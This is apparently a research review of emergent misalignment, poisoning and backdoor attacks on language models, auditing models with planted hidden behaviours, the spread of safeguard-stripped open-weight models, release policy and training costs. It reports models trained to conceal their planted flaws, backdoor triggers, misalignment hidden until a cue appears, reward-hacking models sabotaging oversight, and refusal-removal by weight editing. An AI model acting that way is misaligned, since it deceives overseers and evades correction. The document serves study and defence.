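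Nadaf's experiment is the most direct test of whether the pattern exists before fine-tuning. He extracted it from the original Qwen model, then blocked it throughout training on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the block may have prevented the model from learning that behaviour, not just from generalising it.

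Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that personas are used to explain too much. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the training data. Questions closer to the training data got worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's whole character.

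Li and colleagues also dispute that there is one shared direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the directions from medical and financial advice in an Olmo model scored 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it worse. Li and colleagues suspect that the three original datasets produced similar directions because all of them consist of people asking for advice. Rewriting data as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by about half on average.

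These findings are consistent with persona features of some kind, since adding and removing such features changes behaviour. But they are evidence against a single mechanism that every bad dataset activates.

### Replications and disputed measurements

Schreiber and Goldstein made the largest attempt to repeat the insecure-code result. They reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on both secure and insecure code. They did this twice for each model, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three other models were significantly more misaligned in one of the two runs.

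Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is a product of training for too long. They saved the model at intervals and found that it had learned on average 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so a developer could stop training earlier. This may not work as well for other data. They report that learning the task was harder to separate from misalignment in medical training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly grew steadily as the training loss fell. When they changed the learning schedule for training on financial advice, no run learned the data equally well and behaved much better.

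Whether larger models are more susceptible is also unsettled. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently only above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets and saw no clear relationship with size, though their largest model had 70 billion. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and scored each change as

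Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. A rise from 10% to 55% scores 0.5, and so does a rise from 60% to 80%. The average ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Neither extreme is easy to interpret. The Ministral model also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, and the adapter reached the attention layers in only a quarter of the Qwen model, so the training may barely have touched it.

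After training on insecure code, these open models averaged 0.00 on the original eight questions, even though the training had made them more discriminatory. The questions can therefore miss a real change, and they can also suggest a change where there is little. In *Position*, a critique of the evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored one set of answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd data. Training on unpopular aesthetic preferences produced 5.9% misaligned answers and training on toilet humour produced 4.5%, so a rate of a few per cent after harmful training is hard to interpret without a control.

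It is also unclear how easily further training can reverse the misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an equally quick recovery in Qwen2.5-14B after 40 examples of safe financial advice, then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

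Training on good examples can also hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o almost never gave a misaligned answer to the usual questions. But when a standing instruction told it to format its reply as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. The group found the same pattern in the open DeepSeek-V3.1 and in models that received up to 10,000 good examples after the bad ones. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the code, a control that had helped define emergent misalignment, also gave misaligned answers once the questions mentioned an educational purpose.

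### Poisoned instruction data

In these experiments the person training the model knows that the data is bad, but a developer who collects instruction data from contractors or the web may not. In a poisoning attack, someone slips bad examples into the training data, often to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Ordinary tests will miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

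In 2023 Wan and colleagues showed that 100 poisoned examples in an instruction dataset were enough to make a T5 model treat a chosen phrase as negative. The same year, Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in Alpaca's data, splitting the trigger between the instruction and the input. Studies from this period often reported the amount of poisoned data as a share of the dataset. If an attack's success depends on that share, attacks get harder as datasets grow.

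Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of a model's training data to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training tokens. An earlier pretraining study had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens at that scale.

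The researchers found the same pattern in instruction tuning when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The models still refused when the trigger was absent or slightly wrong. Every dataset contained as many refusals as poisoned examples, so the extra clean data was all ordinary instructions. The experiment shows that adding ordinary instructions does little to weaken the attack, but it did not test the effect of adding many more refusals.

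The pretraining result has a bigger gap, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety tuning that a commercial model would then receive. In a side experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The gibberish attack is also simple, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

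If standard questions can miss a flaw, a developer needs someone to look for it. Researchers test how well this works by hiding a flaw in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. In one such test in 2025, three of four human teams found the flaw, which was a hidden objective. But people can take each test only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, use an AI investigator, which can start each investigation afresh. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain conversations, such as a slant towards Russia's interests when answering policy questions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described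 it. The researchers then trained all the models further not to admit to their behaviour.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
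| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with many prompts generated automatically | 58.0% |
| The target writing the user's side of the conversation, likewise | 53.2% |
| Openings that the target's reply had to start with, likewise | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

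The scoring allows nine wrong guesses without penalty, so these figures are of little use for estimating how often an auditor would raise a false alarm.

The best tools used only the target's output. Tools that used its activations helped on some models, and one of them raised success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 14. But they did worse than plain chat on the models with stronger training against confession. The honesty tool often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. White-box access therefore helps less here than in attacks, at least for an investigator of this ability.

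The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The rate fell to 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, where hardly any tool did better than chat.

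### Planted and natural flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that a tool could score well on their planted flaws and still find nothing in a real case. They trained each behaviour in directly with a narrow fine-tune, and earlier work by Minder and colleagues found that such fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the activations. A tool could detect the planted flaws from these traces, which a flaw that developed gradually in ordinary training might not leave.

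Results on emergent misalignment give the objection some support. Most of the datasets consist of bad answers that a model was instructed to write. With natural, human-written data, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues did find emergent misalignment after tuning on human answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more of it, but the most upvoted ones caused some too, so part of the effect probably came from fine-tuning itself.

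Planted flaws are useful because researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they know the right answer, which they don't know beforehand for natural flaws. Failing to find a planted flaw is more informative than finding one, because an investigator that misses a flaw in a model with readable traces is unlikely to find one in a model without them. This argument is weaker for AuditBench's hardest models, because a model with an accidental flaw may not have been trained to hide it, which could make the flaw easier to find.

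Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways, since nobody knows which way best resembles a future accident. Emergent misalignment is closer to an accident than AuditBench's behaviours are, because researchers train the model only on bad code or advice, and the wider misbehaviour appears without anyone training for it. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that misbehaviour spread in a similar way from cheating that a model learned during production reinforcement learning. After later preference training, the model still misbehaved in some contexts, as the models in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments did.

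## Records of modified models in circulation

People outside research groups also alter open-weight models, most often to stop them refusing requests, and many publish the results for anyone to download. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating removed safeguards. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that over 6,000 models had been altered by one method alone, up from about 600 in 2024. That method edits the weights to suppress the refusal direction and needs no further training.

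### What the counts include

Three studies searched the site more thoroughly and reached different totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) looked for telltale words in the names, tags and descriptions of models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,218 models known to lack safeguards, then used records of the models and datasets each model came from to infer which others lacked them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results into categories.

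| Count | Data up to | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, whether or not they ever had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Uploads that match the search words | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Altered models, compressed copies, mixtures of models, and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with certain tags | Over 6,500 |

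Most entries in the two largest counts are compressed copies. Volunteers make them by storing each weight of an altered model in fewer bits, so that a home computer can run it, and upload them separately. 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies. About three quarters of the models in Lin and colleagues' count were compressed versions of others.

Lin and colleagues' count also includes base models, which never had safeguards to remove. The model they highlight in their abstract, with over 19 million downloads, is a base model from Mistral AI. Five of the ten most downloaded models on their list are base models, and these five account for about 50 million of the collection's roughly 180 million downloads. Sokhansanj's search words included "roleplay", which would also pick up models tuned for fiction.

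The labels on modified models are mostly accurate. In Sokhansanj's tests, 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones.

According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before November 2025. Then a free tool reduced altering a model to a single command, and over the next four and a half months the rate was about 338 a month. The number of accounts publishing such models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. But 41% of the entries have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the FAR.AI measurements showed that small models are less able to answer dangerous questions correctly. The rising count is therefore a poor measure of how much dangerous capability is in circulation.

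### Downloads and users

The 8,608 uploads Sokhansanj recorded had 43.1 million downloads in total, though about a tenth of the uploads had no download figures. Twenty of the 1,303 accounts served 85.8% of the downloads. By comparison, one popular Qwen assistant with its safeguards intact had 38.4 million downloads.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Someone who rents a new cloud machine each day may download the same model each time, which inflates the count. But a single download can serve thousands of customers through a website, and people also share copies on other sites. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of open models in general, uses a more precise measure than the hosting site's raw counts, though no download measure can show who ran a model or what they asked it.

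10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. It used GPT-5 to classify them, and nobody checked the model's accuracy against human judgments. GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. There was no category for harmless applications, although 16% of the total were tools for processing documents. Most of the applications seem to have little following, with an average of about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

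About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the one-command tool came out. 10a Labs attributes it to software that made altered models easier to install and run. If that is right, developers already had more altered models than they needed, and the thousands published since then may have had little effect on use.

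### Hosting rules and removals

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that never refuses will write malicious code on request, but its maker may not have designed it for that, and the policy leaves the company to decide whether the prohibition applies.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found others still on the site that were advertised similarly, including one whose creators claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed only one. The removed model's uploader still offered other altered models, described as unrestricted but without the reference to attacks. If the company acted on the wording, an uploader can avoid removal by changing the description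 without changing the weights.

Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face does not screen for such models in advance and acts only when users report them. They found a "Not-For-All-Audience" label on 16.5% of the models they identified, all of which were still on the site.

Removing a model leaves its copies in place. After 10a Labs had collected its data, an account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, but versions uploaded by other people remained. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had spread to at least one of five other hosting sites. 10a Labs suggests that repackaging is the most concentrated stage of the supply, because three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. Acting against those accounts would affect more models than acting against three original makers, but repackaging is largely automated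 and someone else could take it over.

### Documented misuse

The published cases of misuse are few and mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. It also mentions a cybercrime forum user who asked for help with scam calls and got a recommendation for a tool that removes safeguards. NPR reports no resulting attack or fraud in either case.

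Lin and colleagues looked for organised use of models without safeguards, and found 32 related listings on three underground forums and 52 web applications that ran on such models. Of these applications, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse, the most serious misuse the study documents at any scale.

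A service's advertising is not good evidence of which model it runs on. Markovic (2026) reported in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that security researchers at Sophos had found an uncensored AI service sold by subscription on a hacking forum, but did not identify the model behind it. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, described a chatbot marketed to criminals that turned out to be reselling jailbroken access to a closed commercial model. Lin and colleagues also cite reports that some early criminal chatbots used an old base model, which needed no alteration. Criminals who want a compliant model therefore have at least two alternatives to one with its safeguards removed.

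Other reports describe potential rather than actual crimes. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, January 2026) covers a 293-day study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. The researchers found thousands of servers running open models outside the control of the large AI platforms, and hundreds of cases where someone had removed the safeguards. They warned that hackers could take over these servers to send spam or write phishing messages.

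Police evidence is too general to settle the matter. Europol's *The blueprint of criminal opportunism*, a 2026 report on the most threatening criminal networks in the EU, lists AI among the means they use to expand their operations, but its published summary does not distinguish open models from closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) covers AI of all kinds and finds that scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

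A company that runs its own closed model can search its records for abuse and publish what it finds, but nobody has such records for a model running on a private computer. Most known cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if criminals use modified open models just as often, so the small number of cases involving modified models is only weak evidence that their misuse is rare.

### The dispute over mass distribution

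Critics of distributing modified models argue that it gives dangerous tools to people who could not have made them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection on Hugging Face was "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Stokel-Walker acknowledges that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, so the argument mainly concerns other users. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards once took a senior data scientist, but anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US-funded counterterrorism centre, worries less about the information altered models provide than about the cheerful encouragement some give users who propose violence.

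The developer of one removal tool compares the models to search engines, which criminals also use. He told NPR that a handful of companies should not decide what is acceptable, and that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". The models also have practical uses. Schwartz himself mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter says police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. An ordinary assistant may refuse to write an exploit for a security tester even when the target's owner has agreed to the test.

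Woodward also accepts that altered models help security professionals investigate weaknesses, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article. In the same summary, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the editing method, is reported as wanting a middle way that lets people customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

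Altering a model has clearly become easier, as the critics say, and the jump in publication after the one-command tool supports this. The evidence that this has increased harm is much weaker. No one has measured the benefits either, and the case for legitimate use also rests on examples. Arditi's proposal would suit a security tester, who needs help with exploits but not a model that encourages violence. It would do little about the fully unrestricted versions that people have already copied.

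### Arguments about releasing weights

Hosting rules apply only after a developer has published the original weights, so the larger dispute is over whether to publish them. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, contrasts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours more caution. Both companies have commercial interests in the dispute, as Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia has moved to buy Hugging Face. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute makes a less commercial argument, that the clearest reason to publish weights is to prevent a mass concentration of power.

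Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They make no specific policy recommendations. Modified models are a good example of the dilemma because evidence about their private use is missing and may never become available. According to NPR, the safety report suggests testing models for potential harm before release and letting hosting sites limit access to models trained for harmful purposes. It also warns that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once weights are public.

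Gomes argues that restricting access may weaken safety. If governments or companies cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules, where auditors can see less. Countries without the computing power to train their own models would also become more dependent on the few that have it. He would prefer to leave weights available and build controls into the chips that run them, so that a chip could verify what kind of computation it was performing.

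Most of his evidence for displacement comes from export controls on chips. In one case, US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted processors. This shows that people evade controls on valuable goods, but the smugglers could only move chips that Nvidia had already made and sold. Similarly, a restriction can do little about weights that are already public, but nobody can copy unpublished weights without stealing them. His argument is therefore stronger against withdrawing existing models than against withholding a new one. Chip-level controls would also take years to cover the hardware people already own, and he lists older hardware among the unsolved problems.

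Graded release is a middle course between fully open and fully closed release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and restrict access to more dangerous models. They acknowledge that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argue that this does not show the models are safe, because capabilities are growing and a release is permanent. Their proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, and someone who put it on advocates of restriction instead could reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

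In November 2026 Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), which had already published the weights of GLM-5.3, endorsed stricter tests for releasing weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Z.AI and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that a dangerous ability is more likely to lead to misuse in an open model than in a closed one, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw the model and one altered copy can reach many users. They say a developer should therefore set the capability level that triggers extra precautions lower for an open release. They also expect the most capable open models to be useful mainly to well-resourced attackers, since running and retraining them takes substantial computing power.

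Graded release works only if less strict developers also practise it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The second company's restraint then no longer keeps the model's abilities out of circulation.

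## Accounts of what these models cost to produce

When one developer withholds an ability, how long it stays unavailable depends partly on what it would cost someone else to recreate it. Published cost figures for open models range from a few dollars to several hundred million. Some of this range reflects differences between the models, but much of it reflects which expenses people choose to count, and the best-known figures include very few of them.

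### The figures from 2023

Wang and colleagues spent about $600 on GPT-3 queries to generate the Self-Instruct data, and OpenAI charged them $338 to fine-tune GPT-3 on it. Taori and colleagues put the cost of reproducing Alpaca lower, at under $600. They paid OpenAI under $500 for 52,000 examples, less than a cent each, and priced the training run at under $100 with most cloud providers.

LMSYS put the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna at about $300. At ordinary cloud prices it would have been about $1,000. LMSYS saved the difference by renting spot machines, spare capacity that cloud companies sell at a discount and can take back at any moment, and by using software that resumed training after each interruption.

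Vicuna's $300 training cost excludes the cost of producing its 70,000 conversations. OpenAI had already paid to generate ChatGPT's side of them. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?*, based on an earlier project, that crowd workers cost about $1.30 per example. At that price, Vicuna's data would have cost about $91,000, or about 300 times the training cost.

### What Alpaca's $600 leaves out

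Alpaca's training took three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. Meta reports in *LLaMA* (2023) that pretraining the 7-billion-parameter base model took 82,432 GPU-hours on the same kind of GPU, about 3,400 times as many. If Alpaca's 24 hours cost at most $100, each hour cost at most $4.17, and at that price the pretraining would have cost

82,432 × $4.17 ≈ $340,000

This is a high estimate, because $4.17 is an upper limit and large companies usually pay less than the public rental price. But even at $1.50 an hour, the cost would be about $124,000.

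Developers also do a great deal of trial and error before a final training run. Meta estimated that developing all four LLaMA models used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the four final runs used only 777. If a proportional share of the rest is attributed to the smallest model, its cost rises to about $1.2 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of its final run, so Meta's ratio of 3.4 is high but within that range.

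The reported costs also exclude salaries. In a study of four large models, Cottier and colleagues found that pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost. Five doctoral students and three faculty members at Stanford worked on Alpaca for a little under two months, and one month's pay for a single student would have exceeded $600.

The teacher model also cost money to develop. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of developing GPT-3 at about $4 million, and of GPT-4 at about $90 million. Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, was a later model in the GPT-3 line, so its hardware cost was probably higher than $4 million.

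| Cost | Included in the $600? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Generated instruction data | Yes | Under $500 |
| Training Alpaca | Yes | Under $100 |
| Final pretraining run of the smallest LLaMA | No | About $340,000 |
| Its share of Meta's other development runs | No | About $820,000 |
| Hardware for developing GPT-3 | No | About $4 million |
| Staff at Stanford, Meta and OpenAI | No | Unknown |

The column's total overstates the cost of Alpaca, because Meta and OpenAI built their models for many uses. Vicuna also started from LLaMA, so charging the full cost of LLaMA to both Alpaca and Vicuna would count the same money twice.

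Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, count a wider range of costs than anyone else cited here. They estimated that paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The estimate is useful for their argument that developers should compensate writers, but much less useful for working out what a developer would spend, since most of the text already existed for other reasons.

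### Marginal cost and full cost

The $600 is a marginal cost, the extra money needed to add a behaviour when a base model and a teacher are already available. The full cost is what it takes to create the ability without them. The two can differ greatly even within one company. According to the figures in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took under 2% of the computation used for pretraining, and reinforcement learning used about twelve times as much computation as instruction tuning. OpenAI already had GPT-3, so it could reasonably conclude that tuning was a better investment than training a larger model.

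A student choosing a project, or a criminal who wants an assistant that never refuses, can download the weights and needs to know only the marginal cost. Vonk's $1,200 for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards is a marginal cost. The full cost matters to a government that wants to know who could build such a model if nobody had released one. Releasing weights lowers everyone else's cost from the full cost to something near the marginal cost.

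Early coverage often confused the cost of fine-tuning with the cost of producing the whole model. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) included "with less than $600" in its headline, which suggests that $600 is enough to produce a model like ChatGPT. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's developers, corrected this impression in the article. He thought much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA, which made the base model "still a key bottleneck".

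The comparison table in LMSYS's Vicuna announcement lists training costs in different units. It gives "82K GPU-hours" for LLaMA, $600 in two parts for Alpaca, and $140 for the smaller Vicuna model. All three entries are accurate, but a reader who doesn't convert the GPU-hours to dollars could easily miss that LLaMA's cost is hundreds of times larger than the others.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $294,000

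The same confusion returned on a larger scale with DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the V3 and R1 models. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company priced V3's training at $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
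| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that these costs covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and trial experiments. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from V3's size and training data that the final run should have needed about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which makes DeepSeek's reported number of hours plausible. The calculation does not cover what the company spent beforehand.

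Others compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 with costs that may have covered much more. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that this was a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, which would put those at about $280 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final run at $40 million. DeepSeek based its figure on rental prices, a method that gives estimates about twice as high on average, so a comparable figure for GPT-4 would be around $80 million, or about 14 times V3's. Part of this smaller difference probably reflects general progress in chips and methods, since GPT-4 was nearly two years older.

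Cottier and colleagues' ratios also give a rough estimate of V3's development cost. Multiplying $5.6 million by 1.2 to 4 gives $7 million to $22 million for computing, and adding staff costs in the proportions they found brings the total to between $9 million and $44 million. The ratios come from older, mostly American models, so DeepSeek's true figure could fall outside this range. Including the cost of buying the hardware would make the estimate much higher. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put that cost at $800 million, 20 times the share they charged to the final run.

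Turning V3's base model into R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, cost $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, according to an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* published in September 2025. The total consists of $202,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, $10,000 for creating instruction data, and $82,000 for R1 itself. It excludes the cost of V3's base model and of DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

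Press reports differed in how clearly they separated the $294,000 spent on R1 from the cost of its base model, V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that the figure left out the base model, and reported that estimates for V3 ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* presented $294,000 as the cost of training the model. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared this marginal cost with a forecast of a new model's full cost, which Anthropic's chief executive had predicted could exceed $100 billion, and mentioned the base model only afterwards.

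### The US agencies' objection

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called the $5.6 million figure misleading in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said it omits the "true cost" of data that they allege DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure includes no charge for data. Its table covers only GPU time, and its list of exclusions doesn't mention text from other companies' models. How much this changes the total depends on what "true cost" means. If a company bought ten billion tokens of answers at an illustrative price of $15 per million, it would pay $150,000, under 3% of $5.6 million. If the true cost includes developing the models that wrote the answers, the missing amount is far larger, but the figures for Alpaca and Vicuna leave out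 the same expense.

The agencies' list of a dozen models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1 also weakens the objection. The models include Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which all came out in 2025. DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure in December 2024, so these three can't have contributed to the version of V3 it covers, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but the figure doesn't cover those.

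According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, but described this as incidental. If DeepSeek collected them with other web text, it may have paid almost nothing for them. The original V3 therefore probably benefited from OpenAI's spending, but none of these sources shows how much.

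### What tuning costs now

GPU prices make recent projects fairly easy to compare. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), a biology study, uses a price of $2 per GPU-hour, which it describes as close to the 2026 median rental price for its GPU. DeepSeek had earlier assumed the same price.

At that rate, small experiments cost less than Alpaca did. The training runs in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), on models with up to 4 billion parameters, took 8 to 18 GPU-hours each. *GemMaroc* (2025) reports 48 GPU-hours for teaching Google's Gemma to handle Moroccan Arabic, plus 10 for trial runs. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to generate many answers to learn from. *Glasseek* (2026), which turned the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 into an agent that searches for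 information, reports about 240 GPU-hours for instruction tuning and about 1,536 for reinforcement learning.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning experiment | 8 to 18 | $16 to $36 |
| Moroccan Arabic, with trial runs | 58 | $116 |
| Search agent, both stages | 1,776 | About $3,600 |
| R1, on top of V3's base model | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, post-training | 221,000 | About $442,000 |

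These figures cover only the GPUs. Answers from a commercial teacher model can cost more than the tuning. For *Writing-RL* (2025), a project on training models to write long texts, researchers paid $608.71 for reference answers from four models, including $375.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They can reuse the answers in later training runs.

The Olmo figure covers nine days' use of a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, some of which may have been idle. It includes much work that a narrower account would omit. For example, Ettinger and colleagues instruction-tuned four versions at different learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the four cost about $74,000, of which the version they kept accounts for about $18,000. Narrower accounting may help explain why DeepSeek reported just $10,000 for post-training V3, a model about 20 times the size, although V3's post-training also used a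 different procedure.

Ettinger and colleagues criticise reporting a model's cost as a single dollar figure, citing DeepSeek-V3 as an example, and prefer to report elapsed time. They report 56 days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, including crashes, restarts and evaluations, which would cost $2.75 million. That figure excludes their earlier work developing the recipe on smaller models.

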